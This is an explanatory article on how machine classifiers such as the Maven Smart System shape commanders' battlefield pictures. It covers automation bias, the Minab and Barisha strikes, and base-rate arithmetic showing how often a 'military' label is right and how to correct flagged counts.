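# Trust in automated situational-awareness tools in combat: how machine classifiers shape a commander's picture of the battlefield

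## What is a commander's picture of the battlefield, and where does a classifier enter it?

Automated situational-awareness tools are programs that find and label vehicles, people and buildings in military sensor data and put the results on a map. That map is part of the *operational picture*, the shared map and data that a headquarters uses to track who and what is where. Staff officers used to draw it by hand, with symbols on paper, but software now does most of the drawing. These tools are *decision-support systems*, software that informs or recommends but does not itself use force.

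Armed forces want these tools because their sensors record far more than their analysts can watch. During the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, some drones filmed around the clock and nobody reviewed the footage, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a 2026 explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. An executive of the satellite company Maxar told the centre in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's images.

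A *classifier*, the component that does the labelling, is a trained model that assigns an object to a category, usually with a score. For example, a drone watches a road, a model labels each vehicle civilian or military, and the labels appear on a map in a distant headquarters.

Psychologists call what the commander needs from that map *situation awareness*. The engineer Mica Endsley gave it its standard definition in 1995, with three levels: noticing what is present, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For example, a commander might notice a truck on the road, understand that it is an army truck and the sixth to pass in an hour, and expect a battery of guns to be in place by nightfall.

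The classifier enters near the bottom of this ladder, just above the lowest rung. To label something a "military truck", the model has to recognise the shape of a truck and then infer from that shape who owns it and what it is for. Projection remains mostly beyond it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, separates predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about human interaction, for which it says accurate models do not exist. Where the truck will be in ten minutes is close to a physical question, but why it is going there is a question about people.

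### One truck, from camera to briefing

Suppose the road has two lanes and leads to a bridge. Most of the traffic is cars, buses and farm lorries, with an army vehicle now and then. At ten past two a flatbed truck with a canvas cover comes into view. (The truck and its numbers are fictional. The steps are not.)

The drone's crew can watch the camera's video live. They see more of this truck than anybody else will, including its speed, the way the canvas sags, and the farmyard it pulled out of. People further along the chain get that context only if they go back to the video.

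The model searches each frame of video for patches that resemble the objects in its training data and draws a rectangle around every patch that matches well enough. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, a page from the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has run the imagery side of the Pentagon's Maven programme since 2023, describes the basic task as telling "an object from a non-object". Tracking software then links the rectangles from one frame to the next so that it counts each truck only once. If the model draws no rectangle around a truck, the truck is missing from every later step, and nobody in the headquarters has any sign that it was there.

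The model then categorises the vehicle by computing two numbers from the pixels inside the rectangle. The numbers add up to one, such as 0.83 for military and 0.17 for civilian. Many models find and categorise objects in a single pass, but they can still fail at one and succeed at the other. The 0.83 looks like a probability, but only testing can show whether about 83 of every 100 vehicles given that score are military.

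A threshold then turns the number into a label. If the threshold is 0.80, the truck is labelled "military"; had it scored 0.79, it would have stayed in the civilian traffic. A lower threshold produces more *false alarms* (civilian vehicles labelled military), and a higher one produces more *misses* (military vehicles labelled civilian or not detected). An engineer at the supplier or a staff officer might have chosen the threshold, and that person may not be present when the classifier is used. Once labelled, a vehicle that scored 0.81 can look exactly like one that scored 0.99.

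At this point a person may check the result. In the US system that CSIS describes, the detection appears as a yellow box on the user's screen, and analysts remain responsible for validating the label. They can see the surrounding video and reject a label that looks wrong, but the volume of detections limits how often they can do this. In *VADM Whitworth Delivers Keynote at 2025 GEOINT Symposium*, NGA's director, Whitworth (2025), spoke of millions of detections a day. At ten seconds each, checking one million would take about 350 analysts a full eight-hour shift. Some of the agency's output now skips the analyst. Breaking Defense reported in June 2025 that NGA puts a border with the words "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence) around its AI-generated products, and that, in Whitworth's words, "no human hands" take part in sending them out.

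The truck then becomes a symbol on a military map, but these maps have no colour for "military". The Canadian army's guide, *Military Symbols for Land Operations*, uses blue for friends, green for neutrals, red for hostile forces and yellow for the unknown. *MIL-STD-2525C*, an earlier edition of the US standard for map symbols, has a separate fill for civilian objects, and its table shows a civilian automobile in all four identities, including hostile. This makes sense because a military truck may belong to an ally and a civilian pickup may carry enemy fighters. A person, or a rule that someone wrote into the software, therefore has to decide whether a "military" truck is also "hostile". That decision needs information that is not in the picture of the truck, such as where friendly columns are driving that afternoon.

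The symbol can also show doubt. A still older edition, *MIL-STD-2525B w/CHANGE 2*, provides a two-character field beside it, with a letter for reliability, from A (completely reliable) to F (cannot be judged), and a number for credibility, from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 6. An officer could mark the truck C3, meaning fairly reliable and possibly true. A score of 0.83 has no obvious place on that scale. It does not qualify for the top credibility grade, which requires confirmation from other sources, because it comes from one model using one camera.

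Everyone who shares the map now sees the symbol. Whitworth described an NGA field kit that creates detections close to the front and sends the resulting picture to handheld devices, for users from the brigade commander down to platoon members. A platoon leader may well get the symbol with no imagery analyst nearby to ask.

In the headquarters, staff officers fold the symbol into a summary, which might read "eleven military vehicles westbound since noon", with our truck as one of the eleven. Software is moving into this step too. *Marines expand use of Maven with new AI operational reporting tool* (Terrill, 2026) describes a rule requiring US Marine units, from July 2026, to report their operations as structured data points instead of narrative text. AI tools then combine these into a dashboard for commanders. The Marines aim to gain speed and reduce paperwork. The tool handles units' reports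 on their own activity, not sightings of the enemy, but the change of format matters for both, because a remark that fits easily in a narrative report, such as "the analyst wasn't sure about two of these", is lost in a form unless its designer added a field for it.

The last step is the briefing. The commander sees a cluster of red symbols near the bridge and hears that the enemy is bringing up supplies. The classifier supplied the count of eleven trucks, and people added the conclusions that the trucks belong to the enemy and carry supplies. The commander can ask to see the video, and a good modern system makes that easy, but someone still needs time to check it and a reason to suspect that the count is wrong.

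### The Maven Smart System

The US military's Maven Smart System puts most of this chain on one screen. It came out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 with intelligence work and, according to a CSET case study, changed direction when an Army corps found it useful for directing artillery. *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the government owns the platform and the data company Palantir develops it. The system takes in drone video, satellite imagery, radar, signals intelligence and written reports. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), an Army account of an exercise by the US V Corps, adds social media to the list. CSIS, citing the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that the Middle East command's version had 179 separate data sources in 2024. Users see a single map with friendly forces and possible threats, plus the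 yellow boxes on live video. The boxes come from computer-vision models, some of them NGA's, which also feed other military software, so one model's mistake can appear on several displays.

Maven has spread quickly. Whitworth counted 20,000 active users in May 2025. CSIS puts the 2026 figure at roughly 80,000, but that extrapolates from Palantir's claim that the number doubles every six months. In October 2026 the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands, including the reserves. NATO bought a version for its European headquarters in 2025 and declared it fully ready in June 2026, according to Polish broadcaster TVN24's *Obawy o system NATO. Producent zapewnia*, although Germany and France have not adopted it for their own forces. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026), the Pentagon's AI chief says that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems and is now expanding into logistics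 and budgeting.

### Informing, recommending and firing

"Military AI" covers both a program that draws boxes on video and a missile that picks its own target. A framework from engineering psychology helps distinguish them. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided the work a machine can take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree, from not at all to completely.

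In the road example, filming the traffic is acquisition and sorting it into civilian and military is analysis. Proposing which aircraft could hit the truck would be choice, and releasing the weapon would be action. Tools that only inform, such as the road classifier, stop after analysis, while tools that recommend continue to choice. A weapon that finds, selects and attacks a target with no person involved performs all four stages.

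Maven as a whole goes further than the classifier inside it. CSIS reports that in the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user selects a detected target, compares the aircraft or other assets that could strike it by time, distance and fuel, and then orders the strike from the same interface. An algorithm can propose and rank those assets. The vision model therefore informs, the ranking algorithm recommends, and a person gives the order. The term "decision-support system" fits both the vision model and the ranking algorithm. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses it for everything from recognising friendly forces to generating courses of action. This is normal usage in the field, but it means the term alone does not show how far along the four stages a product goes.

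Parasuraman and colleagues also pointed out that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. An analyst who used to watch a road now checks the boxes a classifier draws on video of the road. How well the analyst does this new job depends a good deal on what they believe about the boxes.

### Trust and reliance

Lee and See's *Trust in automation* defines *trust* as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. For a classifier, this means the operator's belief that the label will be right. *Reliance* is the behaviour of acting on the label. Lee and See distinguish the two because trust guides reliance but does not determine it. An officer who doubts a red symbol may act on it anyway because there is no time to pull up the video, and one who trusts the tool may be too busy to open it.

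Trust is appropriate when it matches what the tool can do. Lee and See call this match "calibration", trust above that level "overtrust", and trust below it "distrust". The word "calibration" can cause confusion because engineers also use it for the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right (*model calibration*). A classifier can be well calibrated in the engineers' sense and still have users who ignore its scores. Trust can also be too coarse. If the classifier does well on tanks and badly on pickups, an operator with one overall opinion of it will be wrong about at least one of the two.

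*Automation bias* is the habit of relying on machine output more than is warranted, and it produces two kinds of error. In a *commission error*, a person follows wrong output, as when the staff report the truck as military because the symbol is red, although the video shows hay under the canvas. In an *omission error*, a person fails to act because the machine gave no alert, as when the classifier doesn't label a passing column and nobody reports it.

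An experiment in *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, produced both errors. Eighty undergraduates did a simulated flying task and had to respond to 100 events, such as a gauge moving into its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The experimenters told these students that the aid could be wrong but the gauges were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these on average, while students without it missed 0.18. On six other occasions, the aid recommended something that the instruments contradicted. Students followed these recommendations 3.92 times on average, and only one student never followed them.

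The students with the aid still did better overall, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it, so taking it away would have made things worse. They also underestimated it, putting its accuracy at around 82 per cent when it was 94. That is distrust by Lee and See's definition, yet they followed the aid even when it contradicted gauges they knew to be perfect. Asking operators whether they trust a tool is therefore a weak test of how they will use it. The participants were students watching dials rather than officers watching a road, but their task was easier than a headquarters' in one respect, because the right answer was always on the same screen.

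*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite failure, in which people reject machine advice that is right, or better than the alternative. The term comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), in which Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, and that they avoid the algorithm even after watching it outperform the human. If the road classifier labels a school bus as military one day, the staff may dismiss a correct label the next, though they might have forgiven a tired analyst the same mistake. Kahn and colleagues add that an officer who is free of automation bias is not necessarily averse to algorithms.

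All of these terms depend on *ground truth*, which is what an object really was, established independently of the classifier. Accepting the label on the canvas-covered truck is a commission error if the truck belongs to a farmer, but sound practice if it belongs to an enemy supply company. Rejecting the label is good judgement in the first case and aversion in the second. An experimenter knows which case it is because they wrote the script, but the officer at ten past two has only the video, the score if the display shows it, and whatever else is known about that road.

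## How can a classifier that controls no weapon influence a strike?

A classifier influences a strike when people act on its output. In the spring of 2022, a US targeting cell used Maven to find Russian equipment in Ukraine and sent the locations to Ukrainian forces, who fired on it. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven* (2026), reports that the Americans called these packages "points of interest" to avoid implying that they were fighting Russia themselves. On their busiest day they sent 267. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), a podcast interview, Manson says that the Ukrainians sometimes fired at a target within seconds of the Americans finding it.

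The influence is harder to see inside a single headquarters because it comes in several small steps, and a person takes part in each.

### What people look at, and what they see

The drone over the bridge road films hundreds of vehicles in an afternoon, and no analyst can study them all. According to CSIS, Maven's software makes the first pass and flags objects of interest so that analysts can concentrate on those. Kraus reports that during a live US raid in Maven's early days, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen. But in the same period, more than half of Maven's detections were wrong.

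Every box the classifier draws takes up the analyst's time, whether or not it is correct. An analyst who spends two minutes on a boxed farm lorry has two fewer minutes for the vehicles without boxes. One of these might be a bus full of soldiers. It might also be a minibus full of families about to park beside the canvas-covered truck, who could be killed if somebody later decides to strike the truck.

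The label also affects how the analyst reads the picture. Psychologists use the term *anchoring* for people's tendency to start from the first answer they meet and adjust too little. Suppose something long and thin lies under the truck's canvas. An analyst who hasn't seen the label might think of a mortar tube or an irrigation pipe. One who has already read "military" is likely to think of the mortar tube first, and then needs a reason to reject it. Being able to see the video doesn't fully protect against this, since the students in Skitka's flying task followed wrong advice even though the correct reading was on the same screen.

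Time pressure leaves even less room for a second reading. One officer in Manson's book, quoted by Kraus, described agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media's *Inside the Pentagon's AI war machine*, a summary of another interview with Manson, describes operators who increasingly click "accept" without being able to see what the machine is showing them or why. Neither account establishes that the accepted detections were wrong. Officers would also accept quickly if the tool were excellent, so nobody could tell from the clicks alone whether the tool was excellent or its detections were going unchecked.

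### Counts, and where the next drone goes

A commander receives a count of the vehicles on the road, most of which will never interest the commander individually. CSIS says software can largely take over counting vehicles and people in an image. It also cites Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven at NGA, who told Manson that large language models can take in thousands of detections and identify patterns across time.

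If the bridge road normally carries four military vehicles in an afternoon and the classifier's count today is eleven, the staff will suspect a build-up. The commander might move guns forward or ask for permission to destroy the bridge. A strike on the bridge would be based on the classifier's output, even though nobody had chosen any of the eleven vehicles as a target or, perhaps, looked closely at one.

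The count can also change when the traffic stays the same. If an engineer lowers the threshold overnight from 0.80 to 0.70, the same lorries produce more "military" labels, and the rise looks just like a reinforcement. If the drone turns away for a minute, the tracking software may lose a lorry and count it again when the camera returns. Errors can also make the road look quiet. If the enemy covers its vehicles with farm tarpaulins and the model labels them civilian, the count drops to one, and the commander may send a supply convoy that way. How much false alarms inflate a count depends on how rare real military vehicles are.

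Detections also affect what the headquarters will see next. There are usually fewer drones than roads, so the staff tend to send the next drone where the last one found something. In the example, they take a drone off a farm track to the north and use it to follow the canvas-covered truck across the bridge. It finds two more trucks there, partly because that is where it is looking. The farm track produces no detections because nobody is filming it. After two days of this, the map shows the enemy moving only on the bridge road.

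A missed truck is harder to correct than a false alarm, at least in principle, because nobody has a reason to take a second look. If the classifier wrongly flags a farmer's truck, a second drone may have a better angle and show hay bales under the canvas. But the staff have to use the second drone to test the label. If they only use it to keep the truck in view, they can follow the farmer for an hour without discovering the error.

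### How a scored guess becomes a fact

The canvas-covered truck scored 0.83. Suppose all eleven trucks scored about 0.85 and the model is well calibrated. The best estimate is then that nine of the eleven are military. If the model's errors are independent, the chance that all eleven are military is 0.85 to the eleventh power, or about one in six.

The briefing leaves out this arithmetic, so the commander hears only of eleven military vehicles and an enemy bringing up supplies. Each person who passed the message on reasonably shortened it for a busier reader, but the plan is now based on a statement with a one-in-six chance of being true. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. A model that mistakes one kind of farm lorry for an army truck will probably do so each time that kind passes, so several of the eleven could be wrong together.

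Manson's description of Maven's map in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026) fits this pattern. She describes white dots that carry an elevation, a coordinate, "what is precisely there" and whether it is friend or foe. She doesn't mention uncertainty, but summaries tend to leave it out, and the real display may well show more than a journalist describes.

There are also fewer people who might question a classification. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven in its first years, wanted users to be able to click on a dot, take its coordinates and target it. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson says that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the military's intelligence side and deliver AI straight to operations. His aim is easy to understand, because he was an intelligence officer who had seen useful information arrive too late or not at all. But intelligence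 staff's job includes asking whether a truck really belongs to the army.

An analyst can record a doubt about a site without it reaching the database used for targeting. On 28 February 2026, at the start of the US air campaign against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The site had once been part of a military compound, and US intelligence still listed it as one. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that, according to officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, some analysts had noticed the changes to the site. It cites earlier Bloomberg reporting that one analyst had logged remarks about the changes as early as 2019, but in a system with no connection to the main database that informs targeting. The old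 classification went into Maven with the other potential targets, and the site came out as a recommended target for the first day.

No classifier made that mistake, as far as anyone has reported. People had classified the site as military years earlier, and nobody updated the entry after its use changed. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data and says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites officials who told The New York Times in March that human error was more likely the cause than new technology. Minab is evidence about the reporting chain rather than machine vision. But a classifier's output passes through the same kind of chain, and in Minab the staff's beliefs about the software added to the problem. According to the Los Angeles Times, some of them expected Maven to flag stale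 or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why. Palantir has since added a function that does something close to this.

### The van at Barisha

A machine detection reportedly came just before US helicopters fired on a van in Syria in 2019. On the night of 26 October, US special forces landed near the village of Barisha to raid the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, who blew himself up. During the raid, the helicopters fired on the van on a nearby road, killing two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30. A third man, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of the arm.

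Maven's part in this became public only in 2026. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) writes that most US surveillance was pointed at the compound, that Maven detected a vehicle human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. In *Maven's dawn* (2026), a version of the article for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi credits Manson's book with the disclosure. The claim therefore rests on one journalist's reporting about a largely classified programme, and the account is only a sentence or two long.

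The Pentagon's account focuses on the men's behaviour. General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded the operation, said a few days later that the van "displayed hostile intent, came toward us, and it was destroyed". There had been fighting nearby. Air Force Times' *CENTCOM commander releases video of raid on Baghdadi compound* (2019) reports McKenzie's statement that fighters at two locations had fired on the arriving aircraft and that others had begun to move towards the troops. According to Good Morning America, McKenzie said that between 10 and 15 militants were killed as they approached, and that the van was carrying some of them.

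Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, later told the US broadcaster NPR that a helicopter had fired warning shots and that the van had accelerated towards it (*Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants*, 2020). After the helicopter hit the van, the men ran towards the compound without raising their hands, which the troops took as further hostile intent, and the helicopter fired again. Urban called the men enemy combatants, but said that they had not opened fire and that the military had found no evidence of weapons.

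Barakat told NPR that the three of them worked at an olive press and that the cousins were driving him home. The shortest route went through Barisha. He said they had no weapons and did not know a raid was under way.

NPR sued for the military's files and obtained a redacted copy of its 2020 assessment, which gives a timeline. Earlier in the night, troops had fired two volleys near the village to keep civilians indoors, though Barakat says the men saw no such volleys. At 11.26 p.m. the troops saw the van approach an intersection where US forces had just fought. It turned towards the compound, with ground troops about 344 metres ahead of it, and drove 165 metres without anyone acting to stop it. At 11.27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road some 15 metres in front of the van, then struck the van as it kept going. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties*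 (2023) points out that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react, on an unlit road.

Other parts of the official case were also weak. A pilot had seen what looked like secondary explosions and concluded the van held weapons, but the assessment could not establish what the explosion was. A defence official had cited initial reports that the van fired on helicopters, but an internal email from 2020 said it hadn't. The analyst who summarised the case recommended a top-secret annex setting out the intelligence that the men were combatants, if any existed. In 2023 Central Command told NPR it had no record of anyone producing one.

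The first review nevertheless cleared the troops and classified the men as combatants. The investigators did not interview Barakat. They also counted missing metadata against the photographs of the van. Metadata records when and where a camera took a picture, and most social media services strip it out. An Airwars researcher argues in Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm* that this was a new hurdle, because none of the 93 requests for information that the group received from military reviewers in 2016 and 2017 had raised metadata. Airwars is not a neutral party, since it had submitted evidence in the case, but its comparison is concrete.

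Central Command opened a second review after NPR's reporting. NPR's *The Pentagon is reinvestigating if troops killed civilians* (2024) reports that Central Command said in 2024 that the review was "nearing the end" and would settle whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the results had not come out by November 2026.

On the public evidence, the men were probably civilians. Their relatives and the survivor say so, the legal aid group that represents Barakat has receipts for olives he took to the press in the days before, and the military has produced nothing specific to show otherwise. This doesn't make the troops' decision unreasonable. Dana Pittard, a retired general who helped lead the campaign against Islamic State, told NPR that the forces were justified in protecting themselves from an approaching van, and that a driver who sees a shot in the dark may naturally put a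 foot on the pedal. Ryan Goodman, a former legal adviser to the Defense Department, said the review examined whether the troops had acted reasonably on what they knew, but did not properly examine whether they had been mistaken.

### What Maven got wrong at Barisha, if anything

The published accounts report only that Maven *detected* a vehicle, which doesn't support the claim that an AI mistook farm workers for terrorists. Calling the vehicle military would be a further judgement, and calling it hostile would be another. There was a van on the road, so if Maven only detected a vehicle, its output was correct.

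In Kraus's account of Maven's early deployment in Somalia, the models helped by detecting people and vehicles, but detecting a person does not establish whether that person is an enemy. Shabibi describes Maven in general as able to recognise "enemy personnel and vehicles", which is looser than what is known about the software of the time.

People made the mistakes on the public record afterwards. They inferred from the van's location and timing that it belonged with the fighters they had just engaged. They took its failure to stop as defiance, a flash as ammunition, and running away as an attack. Each inference made the next easier. This is anchoring again, although the anchor seems to have been the firefight rather than a machine's label.

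Maven may still have played a causal role, because it may have been the reason anyone was looking at the van. According to the assessment, troops saw the van at 11.26, but NPR's account of the assessment doesn't explain how they came to see it. If a Maven box drew their attention, then without the box the van might have driven past unnoticed, or it might have surprised the ground troops at close range, leaving even less time to think. Public information isn't enough to tell which would have happened.

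Early detection is supposed to allow time to act, and here there was a little. At 15 miles an hour, the speed NPR used as an illustration, the van would have taken about 25 seconds to drive the 165 metres it covered under observation, but the warning came only at the end of that stretch.

This assessment depends partly on what the display showed. If it showed a plain box, the error was human from that point on. If it showed a word such as "hostile" or a red symbol, part of the inference came from the machine, or from whoever wrote the rule behind the symbol. It would also help to know whether the commander knew the sighting came from software, and how often that software had been wrong that month.

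A better vehicle classifier would not necessarily have saved the men. It could have correctly labelled the panel van "civilian", but McKenzie's claim was about the people inside, and fighters in Syria could drive vans too. The troops needed to know who was in the van and why it was coming towards them, and they could not have learned either from a label for the type of vehicle.

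## How often is a vehicle labelled "military" really military?

On a road where military vehicles are rare, most of the vehicles that a good classifier labels "military" can be civilian, even if the classifier works exactly as its makers promised. Three numbers determine the *predictive value*, which is the share of flagged vehicles that really are military: the share of military vehicles that the classifier flags (its *detection rate*), the share of civilian vehicles that it flags by mistake (its *false-alarm rate*), and the true share of military vehicles in the traffic (the *base rate*).

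Most people get problems of this kind wrong. *Why Can Only 24% Solve Bayesian Reasoning Problems in Natural Frequencies* (Weber, Binder and Krauss, 2018) cites a meta-analysis in which only 4 per cent of participants found the right answer from probabilities, compared with 24 per cent from counts. It is therefore easier to start with counts and then move to the formula.

### One day's traffic

Suppose the classifier watches a busier road than the one to the bridge. This road carries 2,000 vehicles a day, and 2 per cent of them are military. The classifier catches 90 per cent of the military vehicles and falsely flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones. (All these numbers are invented.)

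- Two per cent of 2,000 is 40, so there are 40 military vehicles and 1,960 civilian ones.
- The classifier flags 90 per cent of the 40, which gives 36 correct flags and 4 misses.
- It also flags 5 per cent of the 1,960, which gives 98 false alarms.
- The map therefore shows 134 military vehicles.

Of the 134 vehicles labelled "military" on the map, 36 are military, a predictive value of about 27 per cent. Nearly three-quarters are civilian, because civilian vehicles are so much more common that the 5 per cent wrongly labelled "military" outnumber the 90 per cent of military vehicles labelled correctly.

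Bayes's theorem is the same calculation with shares in place of counts:

predictive value = (detection rate × base rate) ÷ (detection rate × base rate + false-alarm rate × civilian share)

The numerator is the share of all traffic that is both military and flagged, 0.90 × 0.02 = 0.018. The denominator adds the share that is civilian and flagged, 0.05 × 0.98 = 0.049, for a total of 0.067. Dividing 0.018 by 0.067 gives 27 per cent again.

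A detection rate of 90 per cent is plausible in easy conditions. *UAV-Based Intelligent Traffic Surveillance System* (2025) describes a drone that detected 89.2 per cent of vehicles from a height of 200 metres in city traffic, where drivers had no reason to hide. A realistic false-alarm rate is harder to find. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) tested models on military imagery but merged civilian and military vehicles into one class, so its results don't show how often a model confuses the two.

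Overall accuracy is a poor guide to how often a vehicle labelled "military" is really military. The classifier in the invented example labels 1,898 of the 2,000 vehicles correctly (about 95 per cent). A program that labelled every vehicle civilian would be 98 per cent accurate, but it would miss every military vehicle.

"False-positive rate" can also mislead, because it has two meanings. Engineers usually mean the share of civilian vehicles that the classifier flags, which is 5 per cent here. But Brownstein and Chen (2021), in *Predictive values, uncertainty, and interpretation of serology tests for the novel coronavirus*, use it for the share of positive results that are wrong, which here would be 73 per cent. An officer who hears "5 per cent false positives" from a supplier needs to ask which one the supplier means.

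The flags are still useful for deciding which vehicles to check, though a flag alone is a very bad reason to shoot at one. A vehicle picked at random has a 2 per cent chance of being military, and a flagged one has a 27 per cent chance. An analyst can find 36 of the 40 military vehicles by checking the 134 flagged ones instead of all 2,000.

### The same classifier on a different road

Predictive value depends on both the classifier and the traffic on the road. Brownstein and Chen calculated it for a coronavirus antibody test that has the same two rates as the classifier. Where 10 per cent of people had been infected, 66.7 per cent of positive results would be right, and where 30 per cent had been, 88.5 per cent would be. A staff that comes to trust the classifier near the front, where perhaps a third of the traffic is military, could find that most of its flags are wrong 50 kilometres to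 the rear, where far less of the traffic is military, even though the software is the same.

The invented road has 1 military vehicle for every 49 civilian ones. The classifier is 18 times as likely to flag a military vehicle as a civilian one (90 per cent against 5), so it flags 18 military vehicles for every 49 civilian ones, and 27 per cent of its flags are again correct. For half the flags to be correct, it would have to be 49 times as likely to flag a military vehicle, or 99 times if only 1 per cent of vehicles were military. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper on predicting violent crime, shows that this requirement applies to any method of sorting cases into two groups, including human judgement.

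When targets are very rare, even a tiny false-alarm rate can mean that most flags are wrong. SKYNET, a program of the US National Security Agency, searched Pakistani phone records for people who behaved like known terrorists. According to Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?*, it could cut its false-alarm rate to 0.18 per cent if it missed half of the true matches. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) points out that the agency had records on about 55 million people, so at this rate it could wrongly flag 99,000 of them. If 1,000 of the 55 million had been real targets (a number chosen only for illustration), the program would have caught 500 of them, and about one flag in 200 would have been right. Targets can also be very rare in air defence. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*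 reports that friendly traffic outnumbered enemy traffic by 4,000 to 1 for Patriot missile crews in Iraq in 2003.

The base rate also changes what a score means, so a model that is well calibrated on a test set can be badly calibrated on the road. The canvas-covered truck on the bridge road scored 0.83. Suppose the supplier had tested the model on a set of vehicles that was half military and half civilian, and found that 83 of every 100 vehicles with that score were military, which is odds of about 5 to 1. On a road with 49 civilian vehicles for each military one, the odds fall to about 5 to 49, and the truck has roughly a 9 per cent chance of being military.

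### When civilians flee

Suppose fighting breaks out nearby and civilian traffic triples, from 1,960 vehicles to 5,880, while the number of military vehicles stays at 40. The classifier still flags 36 of the military vehicles, but it also wrongly flags 5 per cent of the civilian ones, which is 294. The number of vehicles labelled "military" on the map rises from 134 to 330.

The extra flags mark vehicles carrying families who are leaving. No military vehicles have been added, so the predictive value has fallen from 27 per cent to 11. The increase looks like a large build-up to a headquarters that sees only the flags.

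A real military build-up could add fewer symbols to the map than a crowd of refugees. If 80 more military vehicles arrived, tripling their number to 120, and civilian traffic stayed the same, the classifier would flag 108 military vehicles and 98 civilian ones as military, 206 in all.

The staff can tell the two cases apart by comparing the number of flagged vehicles with total traffic. The flagged share falls slightly, from 6.7 to 5.6 per cent, when the civilians flee, but rises to 9.9 per cent when the army arrives. The staff can make this comparison only if the system also counts the vehicles it didn't flag and the display shows that count.

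### Correcting the count

The staff can estimate how many military vehicles are really on the road from the total traffic and the classifier's two error rates. The classifier would flag 5 per cent of the traffic if no vehicles were military, and 90 per cent if all of them were. The share it actually flags lies between these figures, and how far it is from 5 towards 90 per cent gives the true military share.

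In symbols, let *m* be the true military share, *d* the detection rate, *a* the false-alarm rate and *f* the share of traffic that the classifier flags. The flags come from two groups:

f = d × m + a × (1 − m)

Collecting the terms with *m* gives f = a + m × (d − a). Subtracting *a* from both sides and dividing by (d − a) gives the correction:

m = (f − a) ÷ (d − a)

On the normal day, the corrected military share is (0.067 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or 0.02, which is 40 of the 2,000 vehicles. On the day of the exodus, the flagged share is 330 ÷ 5,920, or 0.0557, and the corrected military share is 0.68 per cent. That is again 40 vehicles, so the corrected figures show no build-up.

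Epidemiologists have used this formula, which they call the Rogan-Gladen estimator, since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. Machine-learning researchers call it "adjusted count" (*A Comparative Evaluation of Quantification Methods*, 2021). The formula estimates only the total, so the staff still wouldn't know which 36 of the 330 symbols mark army vehicles.

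The estimate is also rough. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the estimate's margin of error. For the normal day, the formula gives a standard error of about 13 vehicles, so a fair report would be "between 14 and 66". For the day of the exodus, the range is zero to about 80. Both ranges assume that the staff know the two error rates exactly and that the model's mistakes are independent.

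Error rates have to be measured, and a small test leaves them uncertain. Edwards and colleagues describe 225 pregnant women in East Africa, of whom 12, or 5.3 per cent, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4 per cent, but with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. Most of that uncertainty comes from the false-alarm rate, which an earlier study had measured on only 32 uninfected women. A headquarters would have the same problem if a supplier tested its classifier on thousands of tanks but only a few dozen farm lorries.

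### When the false-alarm rate has drifted

Suppose the false-alarm rate has risen from 5 to 8 per cent since the test, perhaps because the season or the mix of vehicles on the road has changed, and nobody has noticed. On a normal day, the classifier now flags 193 vehicles, of which 157 are civilian and 36 are military. The staff apply the correction with the old rate of 5 per cent and estimate that there are about 109 military vehicles, when there are still only 40.

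Because the formula assumes a fixed false-alarm rate, it attributes all the extra flags to military vehicles. Heavier traffic makes the error worse. If the same drift happens on the day of the exodus, the corrected count is close to 250.

A fall in the false-alarm rate can be easier to notice. If it dropped to 2 per cent, the classifier would flag about 75 vehicles, and the correction would give minus 29 army vehicles, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues note that such an answer means the assumed rates cannot be right for the data. But 109 army vehicles is a believable estimate, so the staff would get no such warning.

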